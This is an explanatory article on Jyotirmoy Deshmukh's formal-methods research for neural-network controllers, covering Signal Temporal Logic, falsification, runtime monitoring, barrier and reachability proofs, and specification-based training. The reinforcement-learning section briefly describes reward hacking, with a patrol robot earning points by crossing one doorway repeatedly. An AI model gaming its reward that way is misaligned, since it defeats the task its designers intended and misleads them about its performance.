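# Jyotirmoy Deshmukh on what formal methods can and cannot guarantee about neural-network controllers

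## Requirements, falsification and monitoring: his work up to 2018

Jyotirmoy Deshmukh is a computer scientist who works on formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to state exactly what a system must do and check whether it does. He applies them to cars, drones and other machines in which software controls a physical process. He took his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2010 under E. Allen Emerson, a co-inventor of model checking (the automatic, exhaustive checking of a system's possible behaviours), and then held a postdoctoral fellowship with Rajeev Alur at the University of Pennsylvania. He then spent five years as a research engineer at Toyota, where he worked on narrowing the gap between academic research and industrial practice, according to the biography for his talk *Logic-guided and Game-Theoretic Techniques for Planning and Monitoring of Multi-agent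 Autonomous Systems* (2025). In 2017 he moved to the University of Southern California (USC), where he is an associate professor and co-directs the Center for Autonomy and AI.

The machines Deshmukh studies increasingly contain parts that engineers train from data, such as neural networks that recognise obstacles or choose a steering angle. In *Safe Autonomy through Neuro-symbolic AI and Statistical Reasoning* (2025), he described the challenge as adapting the logics and verification algorithms of the past few decades to these learning-enabled components. He and his co-authors did much of the groundwork for this at Toyota, where they worked on ordinary engine software.

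### The closed loop

A controller is software that reads measurements of a physical system and determines what the system does next. The plant is the physical system or a mathematical model of it. The controller and the plant form a closed loop because each acts on the other. In an engine, for example, the controller reads the air-to-fuel ratio from a sensor in the exhaust and sets the fuel injection. The new injection changes the exhaust, and the sensor detects the change after a short delay, when the gas reaches it.

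A neural-network controller is a function from measurements to commands. One can prove facts about that function alone, such as that the steering command never exceeds ten degrees or that a little sensor noise never changes it much. These facts do not establish whether the car stays on the road. Ten degrees may be harmless at walking pace and disastrous on a motorway, and each command changes the measurement on which the next one depends. A series of sensible corrections, each arriving slightly late, can build into a growing swing. Checking for this requires analysing the controller and the car together over time.

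### Signal Temporal Logic and robustness

That requires a language for describing behaviour over time. Deshmukh's papers use Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004 for analogue circuits. An STL specification combines inequalities on measured quantities using "and", "or" and "not", and the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which applies over a window of time. For example, □[0,100](x < 3) means that x stays below 3 from time 0 to 100.

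A run of the system either satisfies this specification or violates it, but engineers usually want to know by how much. Robustness measures that margin. In the example, it is the minimum of 3 − x(t) over the whole window, so a run in which x peaks at 2.6 scores 0.4 and one in which x peaks at 3.2 scores −0.2. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), also interprets the score as how far a run can shift and still satisfy the specification. The first run, for instance, still satisfies it if x shifts by less than 0.4 at every instant, in any direction.

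A longer specification gets its score from the scores of its parts. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger; "always" takes the minimum over its window, and "eventually" takes the maximum. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a car that must stay under 120 miles per hour and 4,500 engine revolutions per minute. A run that peaks at 118 and 4,400 has margins of 2 and 100, so it scores 2. The sign of such a score is reliable, but its size depends on the units, because miles per hour and revolutions per minute aren't directly comparable.

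### Why Toyota's models resisted proof

Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, distinguish testing from verification. A test campaign covers finitely many inputs and settings, while throttle angles and sensor errors vary continuously, so the system remains "almost everywhere, untested" however many tests engineers run. Verification means a proof that covers all inputs and settings. But engines mix continuous physics with discrete switching, and no algorithm can decide every verification question for such hybrid systems in general.

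Undecidability in general does not rule out verifying a particular engine, and the practical obstacles were the bigger problem. Each verification tool at the time handled a restricted class of models: SpaceEx needed piecewise-linear dynamics, Flow* needed polynomial ones, and C2E2 needed the designer to supply bounds on how fast neighbouring trajectories drift apart. Toyota's models had lookup tables, variable delays, strong nonlinearity and a lot of switching. They were also written in Simulink, a commercial block-diagram language whose formal semantics are not always available, and some blocks were black boxes. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*, a Toyota position paper by Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues, adds that the standard proof technique encloses all reachable states in a larger, simpler set. If the enclosure is crude, it overlaps unsafe states that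 the engine never visits, and the tool raises a false alarm. They thought it nearly impossible to build accurate enclosures for industrial models without losing soundness.

Bartocci and colleagues also object that exact models exist for software and digital circuits but not for the physical world, and they call complete formal verification of cyber-physical systems "impossible, if not meaningless". Faster computers would not resolve this objection. Deshmukh and his co-authors did attempt proofs about models, however. The 2016 article includes one for an engine model reduced to four state variables. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function whose zero level no trajectory crosses towards the unsafe states.

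The Toyota group also published engine-control models as a challenge for other researchers, in *Powertrain control verification benchmark* (Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2014). In *Meeting a powertrain verification challenge* (2015), Duggirala, Fan and colleagues reported what they believed to be the first verification of one of these models, using C2E2. Roohi, Wang and colleagues used simulation and statistics on the most complicated model in *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark* (2017), and obtained a result for at least 98% of the possible initial operating conditions.

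A proof also needs a precise requirement, and often nobody had written one down. Jin, Donzé and colleagues cite requirements such as "better fuel-efficiency", which no tool can check. Kapinski and colleagues give two reasons why precise requirements are hard to write. Designers cannot foresee every way in which physical components will interact, so they cannot write rules for all of them. Some of what an engineer expects, such as a response that looks smooth, is also hard to express in existing specification languages. The problem is worse with old code. In the slides for *Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, a talk on joint work with Jin and colleagues, Deshmukh gives the maintainer's complaint as "It's working, but I don't understand why!" He asked in that talk what formal reasoning can do for people who can simulate a system but have only a vague idea of what it should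 satisfy.

### Falsification

One answer is to assume that a violation exists and go looking for it. Falsification turns the search into the minimisation of a number:

1. The engineer describes the allowed inputs by a few parameters. A throttle signal might be a train of pulses with an adjustable height and period.
2. The simulator runs the closed loop on one choice of parameters and records the run.
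3. The tool computes the robustness of that run. A negative score is a violation, and the search stops there with a concrete run that the engineer can replay and debug.
4. If the score is positive, an optimiser picks new parameters in the hope of a lower score, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

If the requirement is "x stays below 3", an input whose run peaks at 2.6 scores 0.4, and one whose run peaks at 2.9 scores 0.1. A pass-or-fail test would rate the two the same, but the optimiser can use the scores to keep searching near the second input, and may reach a run that peaks at 3.2 and violates the requirement. The method does not need the plant's equations, so it works on anything engineers can simulate, including lookup tables and black boxes.

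Kapinski and colleagues tried this on a simplified model of an engine's air-fuel control. The specification required the air-fuel ratio to stay within 2% of its reference value from second 11 to second 50. The search could vary the engine speed between 900 and 4,000 revolutions per minute, the throttle pulses up to 61.2 degrees with periods of 5 to 10 seconds, and the error of the air-fuel sensor within 1% either way. S-TaLiRo, limited to 1,000 simulations, found a violation in about 400 seconds, and Breach, a tool by Alexandre Donzé, found one in about 30. RRT-REX, which grows a tree of short simulations to cover the state space, took 325 seconds on average over ten trials. S3CAM, which splices short simulations together, could not represent the exhaust delay, so the team replaced the delay with an approximation, but the tool then ran out of memory. It succeeded only after they doubled the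 permitted sensor error and cut the run to 15 seconds. One model is not enough to rank the four tools, but the results show how much the outcome depends on fitting the tool to the model.

### Mining requirements, and what a failed search is worth

Falsification still requires a specification. Jin, Donzé and colleagues developed a method in which the designer writes only a template with blanks, such as "the pressure stays below π", and an algorithm fills in the values from simulations. The algorithm finds the tightest value that all recorded runs satisfy, then uses a falsifier to search for a run that violates the resulting specification. If the falsifier finds one, the algorithm adds it to the recorded runs and loosens the value. The loop ends when the falsifier finds no violation. For many templates, raising a parameter can only make the specification easier to satisfy (or only harder),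 so a binary search finds the tight value quickly.

They ran it on an experimental diesel-engine model of more than 4,000 Simulink blocks. The inputs were a step in fuel injection and a constant engine speed, and they studied the pressure in the intake manifold. The falsifier disproved seven candidate values for the peak pressure and failed to disprove the eighth, after 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. Then they mined the settling time, which is how long the pressure takes to come close to its reference value and stay there. After four rounds, the mined settling time was almost as long as the simulation, and the error was still above tolerance because the pressure was oscillating. The designers confirmed that this was a real bug, and the team traced it to one wrong value in a lookup table.

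This is the best evidence in the Toyota papers for the method, and it bears directly on the closed loop, because a wrong table entry showed up as an oscillation of the engine. It also shows that a person has to read the output, because a mined specification describes what the design does, including its faults. In Deshmukh's slides, the engineer therefore asks the designer whether the mined values are acceptable.

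A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. No solver can guarantee finding the true minimum of a general nonlinear problem like this one, and the optimiser tries only inputs from the family that the engineer described. Deshmukh acknowledges "Limited formal guarantees" in his slides. Jin, Donzé and colleagues argue that a specification which survives extensive attempts to disprove it is still useful and is likely to be close to the actual requirement. They add that, in their experience, sound verification tools had not scaled to systems of this complexity.

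The point about scale is hard to dispute for 2013. The word "likely" is harder to defend, since no probability supports it, and a result in the same paper shows how wrong a specification can be even when a search fails to falsify it. On a model of a four-speed automatic transmission, they mined the shortest time that the gearbox stays in second gear after shifting into it. With S-TaLiRo as the falsifier, the answer was 1.79 seconds. With their own falsifier, built on Breach, they found a stay of about a tenth of a second, so the first answer was false even though S-TaLiRo had not falsified it. They attributed the difference largely to the inputs, because they had added a parameter for the moment of initial acceleration and ruled out braking and accelerating at once. Robustness also stays flat until the gear switches, which gives the optimiser little guidance, and for this specification random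 sampling worked better than local search. They warn against using the result to judge the two tools.

Among the open challenges in their Toyota position paper, Jin and colleagues already propose attaching a probability to falsification results by combining falsification with statistical model checking, which estimates from random simulations how probable a violation is.

### Monitoring a run before it ends

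Robustness as defined so far can be computed only from a complete run. This wastes computation when a simulation takes hours but goes wrong in the first minute, and it is useless for a monitor on board a vehicle, which must evaluate the run while it is in progress. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) replaced the single score with an interval that contains the final score no matter how the run continues.

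Suppose the specification is "x stays below 3 from time 0 to 100", 40 time units have passed, x has peaked at 2.6 so far, and x can physically never exceed 5. The final score cannot be higher than 0.4, because x has already reached 2.6, or lower than 3 − 5 = −2. The interval is therefore [−2, 0.4], and the specification could still be satisfied or violated. If x now reaches 3.2, the upper end drops to −0.2. The simulation can then stop, because an upper end below zero means that every continuation violates the specification. Similarly, a lower end above zero means that every continuation satisfies it.

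For a nested specification, the algorithm keeps such intervals for every sub-formula and updates only those that a new measurement affects. Some specifications without a time limit need almost no memory. For "x always stays below 3", the algorithm only has to store the smallest margin so far.

Deshmukh and colleagues measured the time saved on a diesel-engine model that took five seconds to simulate one second of operation. They ran 1,000 simulations, checking each against a limit on overshoot. The monitor ended 801 of them early and cut the total time by about a fifth, from 33.4 hours to 26.2, so the stopped runs had, on average, roughly a quarter of their length left. When they chose the time window so that no run could end early, monitoring added about 0.1% to the running time.

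These bounds are certain, given the range of x, but they don't reflect where x is heading. In the example, the interval stays at [−2, 0.4] whether x is drifting around 1 or climbing steeply towards 3, and it gives no warning until the violation has happened. Other researchers had proposed filling in the missing part of the run with a forecast. Deshmukh and colleagues chose not to, arguing that nobody can formally trust a score computed from incomplete data. He began working on predictive monitors with statistical bounds on the forecast error only later.

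## Proofs about neural-network controllers, 2018 to 2023, and where they stopped scaling

In 2018, the year after he moved to USC, Deshmukh and three Toyota engineers proved that a neural network steering a model car would never let it stray far from its path. Most formal work on neural networks at that time treated the network alone, but Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues thought it more valuable to analyse the network inside the closed loop (*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, 2018). Their proof used a barrier certificate, as the Toyota group's proof for its reduced engine model had.

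### How the barrier proof works

Plant and controller combine into one equation, ẋ = f(x), where x is the state of the system and f gives its rate of change with the network's command already substituted in. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, B is falling along the motion, i.e. ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0.

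The system could get from a starting state to an unsafe one only by passing through B = 0 while B was rising, and the third condition rules that out. The proof therefore covers all future time and doesn't require computing any trajectory exactly.

The hard part is finding B. Tuncali and colleagues search for a B of the form W − ℓ, where ℓ is a constant and W is a polynomial with unknown coefficients. In their case study W is quadratic, so the boundary B = 0 is an ellipse.

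1. The program simulates the closed loop from random states. W has to be positive and decreasing at every recorded state. Once the state is a known set of numbers, each of these requirements is a linear inequality in the unknown coefficients, so a linear-programming solver can find coefficients that satisfy them all.
2. dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, searches the whole region between the starting set and the unsafe set for a state where W fails to decrease.
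3. If dReal returns such a state, the program simulates from it, adds the new inequalities and solves the linear program again.
4. If dReal proves that no such state exists, the program picks an ℓ for which the ellipse encloses the starting set and stays clear of the unsafe set. dReal checks both facts, and if either fails, a binary search tries another ℓ.

The procedure uses simulations only to find candidate polynomials, so running few of them does not weaken the proof. It can end without an answer if the linear program has no solution or the iterations run out. That leaves open whether the car is safe, since a different kind of polynomial might have worked.

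### The path-following car

The model car drives at constant speed V, and the network sets its turn rate. When the path is a straight line, the car's state consists of its distance d from the path and the angle θ between the path and the car's heading. The equations simplify to ḋ = V sin θ and θ̇ = −h(d, θ), where h is the network. The car starts within 1 unit of the path, with its heading within about 11 degrees of the path's direction. It is unsafe if it gets more than 5 units from the path or turns roughly perpendicular to it.

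The network has one hidden layer with smooth, S-shaped activation functions. Earlier verification work had concentrated on ReLU networks, whose neurons compute max(v, 0) and are therefore piecewise linear. dReal can handle the smooth functions too. Tuncali and colleagues repeated the proof for hidden layers of different widths and averaged the total time over 30 runs for each:

| Hidden neurons | Average total time (s) |
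|---|---|
| 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 35 |
| 300 | 746 |
| 500 | 643 |
| 700 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 153 |

Increasing the number of neurons a hundredfold less than tripled the time taken. The slow cases at intermediate sizes come from dReal, which took about 380 seconds per query at 300 neurons but 19 at 700. Tuncali and colleagues attribute this to the solver's heuristics and conclude that the approach scales well with the number of neurons.

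That is fair for width, but every row of the table concerns the same system with two state variables. dReal cuts the region into boxes, bounds the formula on each box and discards the boxes where no violation can occur. An extra neuron makes the formula longer, while an extra state variable adds another dimension to cut. If a proof needed 100 cuts in each dimension, two variables would mean 10,000 boxes, and the twelve variables of a typical drone model would mean 10²⁴. dReal needs fewer boxes than that, but the experiment doesn't show how many fewer. The authors write that they had not tried real designs "and have thus not encountered the concomitant scalability challenges".

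### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is about the two equations above. They contain no sensor noise, delay, wheel slip or change of speed.

The team also proved safety only for a single straight line, although it trained the network on a path made of several straight pieces. The angle error jumps at a corner, and the guarantee continues to hold only if the car is still inside the ellipse after the jump. The team tested other paths informally, watching some random examples and finding the behaviour reasonable.

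Tuncali and colleagues' third assumption is that the deployed controller uses exactly the weights and functions that dReal checked. But MATLAB, which ran the simulations, and dReal may evaluate an exponential function slightly differently, and the software in a real car could differ from both. Such differences still cause trouble. This year they forced the organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks without a plant, to rewrite their rules. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that an input very close to the boundary of a property can count as a violation under one implementation of floating-point arithmetic and not under another. They chose one fixed software version to decide whether an input counts as a violation, which makes the verdicts repeatable but,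 as they admit, doesn't settle which verdict is right in borderline cases.

### Turning the specification into a network

The 2018 method proves only that the system never enters an unsafe set. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extended closed-loop proof to any STL specification with a time limit. The team again included Deshmukh and Toyota researchers. Their method checks whether the robustness score is positive for the run from every possible starting state.

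Their construction rests on the fact that robustness is built from minimums and maximums, and that a few ReLU neurons can compute these exactly:

min(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)]

The car in the earlier example has a margin of 2 on its speed limit and 100 on its engine limit. The first term is then 102, the last is 98 and the other two are zero, so the formula gives ½ (102 − 98) = 2, the smaller margin. For an "always" over many instants, the network computes the minimum in pairs, like a knockout tournament. A hundred instants need only seven rounds, so this part of the network gets deeper very slowly as the run gets longer. Its weights follow from the formula and need no training, and the authors concede that "neural network" is a bit of a misnomer.

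Hashemi and colleagues also model the plant as a ReLU network, which takes the current state and command and outputs the next state. They then chain together one copy of the controller and plant for each time step. Extra neurons carry the earlier states forward, so the specification network at the end receives the entire run. The result is a single large network that takes the starting state and outputs the robustness score.

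Verification then reduces to reachability, the standard problem of determining which outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. If all of those outputs are positive, the specification holds for every starting state. This is useful in practice because other groups have already built reachability tools. Fainekos (2024), one of the Toyota co-authors, names five candidate tools, including CROWN and NNV, in the talk *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Feedback Controllers for Temporal Logic Tasks*.

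For controllers with other activation functions, the team uses sampling. They bound how fast the robustness can change as the starting state changes. If the bound is 2 per unit of distance and a sampled state scores 0.4, then every state within 0.2 of it also satisfies the specification. With enough samples, these neighborhoods cover the whole starting set. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so sampling does not solve the problem of size.

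### Exact and approximate runs

A reachability tool pushes a whole set of states through the network, layer by layer. If every state in the set is on the same side of a neuron's switching point, the neuron acts as a linear function and the set stays whole. If the set straddles the switching point, an exact method has to split it in two and track both parts. According to the slides for *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, every neuron can in theory double the number of sets. An approximate method instead encloses both parts in one larger set, which is much faster, but the larger set also contains outputs that the network never produces.

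Deshmukh showed the drawbacks of this choice in a workshop talk, *Logical Specifications meet Learning-based Control*. Three of his test cases have results for both methods. The network columns give the layer sizes, starting from the input.

| Time steps | Plant network | Controller network | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3, 10, 10, 10, 2 | 2, 50, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 | proved in 1,167 s | not proved, 35 s |
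| 50 | 4, 10, 10, 3 | 3, 100, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 | proved in 1,903 s | not proved, 43 s |
| 53 | 2, 10, 10, 2 | 5, 20, 20, 20, 1 | proved in 260 s | proved in 24 s |

A property can be true and still come back "not proved". In the first two cases the exact run proved the same property, so the approximate enclosure must have included negative scores that no real run of the model produces. The Toyota group had met the same problem with engines, where crude enclosures caused false alarms. Here the approximate method was 11 to 44 times faster but gave no usable answer in two of the three cases.

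The same slide lists four more exact runs. One covered 32 steps and took 78 seconds. The other three covered 35 steps and took between 1,023 and 2,369 seconds. The fastest of these three disproved the property, which an overlapping enclosure can never do. Running time does not depend only on the number of steps, since the 100-step proof was faster than two of the 35-step runs.

The 100-step case also helps explain why exact methods work at all. Its plant and controller have about 80 neurons per step in their larger layers, or 8,000 over the run, which could produce 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ sets in the worst case. The computation finished in under twenty minutes, so nearly all of those neurons must have stayed on one side of their switching points. That happens when the set of states stays small as it moves. A wider starting set, a longer run or more state variables make splits more likely, and each neuron that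 splits the sets can double their number.

### Deshmukh's verdict

He drew much the same conclusion from his table, writing on the slide that the method "Looks promising, but suffers with length of trajectory, number of states". The slides are undated, but he probably presented them in December 2023, since they were for a workshop at the Conference on Decision and Control (CDC) and advertise his talk there that Friday on a CDC 2023 paper.

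A theoretical result supports Deshmukh's point about time horizons. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a neural-network control system ever reaches a given set of states, even for trivial plants and ReLU controllers of fixed depth with three inputs and three outputs. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this limit by fixing the number of steps in advance. The barrier method covers unlimited time but sometimes ends without an answer.

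His next slide is titled "Elephant in the room: the NN plant model". In the 2023 method, the plant model is itself a neural network, usually fitted to data, and the proof is about that network. Hashemi and colleagues had a good reason to allow this, since nobody has reliable equations for many systems. But a proof about the fitted network applies to the machine only if the two behave alike over the whole run.

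Small errors in the plant network can grow large in the closed loop. Suppose the network is off by at most 0.001 at each step, and the loop magnifies any existing difference by at most 5% per step. After 100 steps the model and the machine could be 2.6 apart. If the loop instead shrinks differences by 10% per step, the gap stays below 0.01. In the second case, a proof with a robustness margin of 0.1 on a position limit would carry over to the machine, which is one good reason to prove a margin and not just that the limit holds. But the 0.001 bound has to hold at every state the system might visit, and data show the error only at recorded states.

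Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues had raised this objection in 2018, that nobody has an exact model of the physical world. A learned plant strengthens it, because an engineer can't read and criticise the model as they could the equations for the 2018 car.

Deshmukh still did not give up on proof. Elsewhere in the same talk, he asks whether a controller trained from a specification is optimal, and answers "Needs verification". He also lists statistical guarantees, "instead of absolute guarantees", among the things learning-based methods can offer, but does not say he prefers them.

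### Closed-loop tools in 2026

His verdict is three years old, a long time in this field, and needs checking against newer tools. The best place to check it is ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition with a category for closed loops that contain neural-network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four tools on twelve benchmarks. The plants are physical equations rather than fitted networks, and most of the specifications are simple, such as avoiding a region or reaching a goal in time. The benchmarks therefore don't repeat the 2023 experiments, but they do test the two limits he named.

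The number of states looks like less of a barrier than it did in his table. In one benchmark, a quadrotor drone with twelve state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has to reach a certain height and stay there within five seconds, or 50 control steps. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after its team shrank the starting ranges to a hundredth of their width. The benchmark is also easier than its twelve states suggest, because six of the variables start at exactly zero.

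Long trajectories are still hard to verify, at least when they involve many control steps. In the CartPole benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The system has only four state variables, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification runs to ten seconds, which makes 500 control steps. Only CORA proved anything about it, and only from a starting set with each side cut to 40% of its length, or under 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency of control steps causes the difficulty, since each step adds some over-approximation to the set that enters the next.

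The specification can also be an obstacle. A spacecraft-docking benchmark remains unsolved even though it has only four state variables and linear dynamics. The organisers blame its nonlinear safety limit, under which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft. The JuliaReach team did complete a proof for half the original range of starting velocities.

Verification time also depends on how the controller was trained. For a robot that must reach a goal and avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. No change to the verification tool in this year's report produced a speed-up anywhere near as large.

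Between 2025 and 2026, with the same benchmarks and hardware, the set of proved, disproved and undecided cases was "essentially unchanged", according to Sasaki and colleagues. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's developers reworked some libraries and cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. Four tools on a fixed set of problems are a narrow sample of the field, but the organisers know the field well and still describe their networks as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Tuncali and colleagues had already reached a thousand neurons in 2018, on a much easier plant.

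Verification of networks on their own is a more active area. Eleven teams entered VNN-COMP in 2026, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the benchmarks include image-recognition networks far larger than any controller in ARCH-COMP. Some of this progress carries over to closed-loop verification, since CROWN-Reach builds on α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026. But a network on its own needs only one pass, while a controller in a loop needs one for every control step, and the plant must be analyzed between steps. Even for single networks, Ladner and colleagues call verification an open problem.

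No tool in either competition checks whether its model matches the real machine. Physical equations are easier to inspect than a fitted network, but somebody still has to show that they describe the machine accurately, and a small mismatch can reverse the result. In an example from ARCH-COMP, a controller has half a second to bring a single pendulum within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright and must then keep it there for another half second. Three of the tools model the controller as software that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and all three prove that it succeeds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously. With the same network and pendulum, it found a run that misses the deadline.

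## Specifications for training, perception and testing, 2019 to 2026

In the same workshop talk in which he judged exact verification, Deshmukh said that logic can reduce the effort of learning, because a specification gives structure to the problem and rules out samples not worth trying. Logic can also make the result easier to explain, and it offers a path to assurance. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *The marriage of logic and learning* (2023), he had said that the success of combining the two depends on whether the techniques apply and scale to real-world systems.

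### Training from a specification

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. An engineer has to write the reward function, and a poorly written one can lead to reward hacking, in which the controller earns a high reward without doing the job. For instance, a patrol robot that earns a point each time it enters a room can collect points by stepping back and forth across one doorway. Rewards also usually depend only on the current state, which makes a task like "visit A, then B, then C" awkward to express.

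Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, derive the reward from a specification instead. Deshmukh is one of the authors, and the method works as follows:

1. The engineer writes the task as a symbolic automaton, a diagram of stages joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a condition on measured quantities, such as x ≥ 4, and the robot moves to the next stage when it meets the condition. The last stage is the accepting one, where the task is complete.
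2. The program pairs the robot's position with its current stage. The pair records how much of the task is done, so the controller needs no other memory of the past.
3. The program gives each pair a potential, which estimates the distance still to cover. This is the distance to the next region plus the distances between the regions after that. It is zero once the task is complete.
4. Each step earns the potential before the step minus the potential after it. Completing the task earns a fixed bonus as well.

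Suppose a robot at (0, 0) has to reach the region where x and y are both at least 4. Its potential is the sum of its horizontal and vertical distances to the region, which is 8. A diagonal step to (1, 1) lowers the potential to 6 and gives a reward of 2. Stepping back gives a reward of -2, so the robot gains nothing by going in circles.

With the bonus alone, the expected total reward is the bonus multiplied by the probability of completing the task, so a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected reward also maximises that probability. But a robot that never completes the task by accident gets no feedback, so the team added the potential. Their second theorem states that, with this addition, an optimal policy still maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. The automaton must have a final accepting stage, which Deshmukh notes is true for any STL specification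 with a time limit.

The paper's definition of the reward leaves a gap in this second theorem. Over a whole run, the step rewards add up to the starting potential minus the final one, so a failed run earns more if it ends near the goal. With a success bonus of 10, a policy that succeeds in 50% of runs and otherwise ends 10 away from the goal averages 5 − 5 = 0 on top of the starting potential. A policy that succeeds in 45% of runs and otherwise ends 1 away averages 4.5 − 0.55 = 3.95, so it earns a higher shaped reward even though it fails more often. The conflict disappears if some policy can succeed every time, or if the program sets the potential to zero at the end of every run.

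Deshmukh's "Needs verification" applies here because the guarantee depends on the learning algorithm finding an optimal policy. He also warns that a suboptimal policy may have zero probability of satisfying the specification, so getting close to optimal may not be enough. A policy trained from a specification therefore still needs to be checked.

The experiments used small grids, where the agent slipped into a neighbouring direction one time in ten. On a 25-by-25 grid with three regions to visit in order, the new reward produced working policies relatively quickly. The agent learned nothing useful in 50,000 rounds of training with either the bonus alone or an older automaton-based reward, which is given only when the agent enters the next region. On a smaller grid with walls and two possible routes, the bonus alone also did well, which surprised the team. The older reward steered the agent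 towards the route with fewer stages, although that route was longer.

This is decent evidence that a specification can reduce learning effort, but only for agents on a grid. The team left guarantees for continuous space to future work. The automaton also makes failed runs easier to explain, since an engineer can look up which stage a run never finished.

Deshmukh's group trains neural-network controllers directly on the robustness score, using formulas rewritten as networks so that the training algorithm can work out how each weight in the controller affects the score. In his slides, a simulated quadcopter learns in under seven minutes to land on a moving platform, a task of 1,500 time steps. He also notes that convergence depends on how many hours graduate students put in.

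### Rules for perception

A controller can only act on the perception system's output, and Deshmukh says in *Unlocking the Road Ahead* (Fan, 2024) that perception remains "the toughest challenge for engineers to break through". STL is also poorly suited to perception because it describes a fixed list of signals. The number of objects in a camera frame varies, and a useful rule has to follow each one from frame to frame.

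Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Deshmukh and three colleagues introduced in 2018, lets a formula refer to every object in a frame, to an object's class and to the detector's confidence in it. A formula can also freeze a frame and refer back to it when describing later frames. Deshmukh's slides end with an example rule: if the system detects a person with confidence of at least c1, its confidence in that same person should not fall below c2 in the next four frames.

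With c1 = 0.8 and c2 = 0.6, a detector that scores a pedestrian 0.9, 0.85 and then 0.4 breaks the rule. A detector that labels a statue as a person with a steady score of 0.9 satisfies it. A detector that misses the pedestrian entirely also satisfies it, because the rule applies only after a detection. The rule checks only that the detector's outputs are consistent with each other, so satisfying it does not show that they are correct.

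Perception software can be checked for consistency from one frame to the next without anyone labeling the video. Deshmukh explained the idea in 2019 to USC Viterbi, his university's engineering school. People who see a car in one frame expect a car nearby in the next, and he called this one of several "sanity conditions" that perception should meet before deployment. His group had just tested two object detectors, YOLO and SqueezeDet, on raw driving video. The group found missed objects, phantom objects, and a cyclist classified as a pedestrian when the bicycle was viewed from behind.

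Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) illustrate the danger of such inconsistencies in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* with the Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. Its sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software never settled on one class of object and so could not predict the person's path, a failure that a consistency rule addresses.

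Checking these rules while driving is feasible for simple scenes. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built a monitor for TQTL and a spatial extension of it, and connected the monitor to a driving simulator. One of their rules requires any object detected with confidence above 0.8, away from the image edges, to have been present in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. Another requires an object's bounding boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30%. With ten objects in view, each rule took around 0.6 milliseconds per frame, well within the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second. However, going from five objects to ten multiplied the time for the first rule by almost 40.

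### Are the logics expressive enough?

In his talk, Deshmukh listed as an open problem whether existing spatio-temporal logics are "expressive/interesting enough". His own papers show why he might doubt it, since each new logic fills a gap in an older one. TQTL cannot describe overlap or occlusion, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues added spatial operators. Their logic can require every three-dimensional bounding box to contain at least one point from the laser scanner. This goes somewhat beyond consistency, because it checks objects detected with one sensor against another sensor's measurements. If labels are available, the logic can also limit how far the detector's output may differ from them. The team also found inconsistencies in the labels of public driving datasets when they treated those labels as a detector's output.

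More expressive rules take longer to check. For a rule that mentions three objects at once, a program must consider 125 combinations in a frame with five objects and 1,000 in a frame with ten. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore identify a restricted part of their logic whose rules a program can always check in polynomial time.

Adding more operators may not be enough, because a rule about people needs something to decide which pixels are a person, and that is usually another neural network. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that these extra networks are often slow, brittle and misaligned with the intended meaning. They instead write rules directly over embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents an image. In their tests on robot manipulation, the verdicts closely matched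 the true ones. This approach probably loses some of the explainability that Deshmukh hopes for, because an engineer can picture "within two metres" more easily than a region of embedding space.

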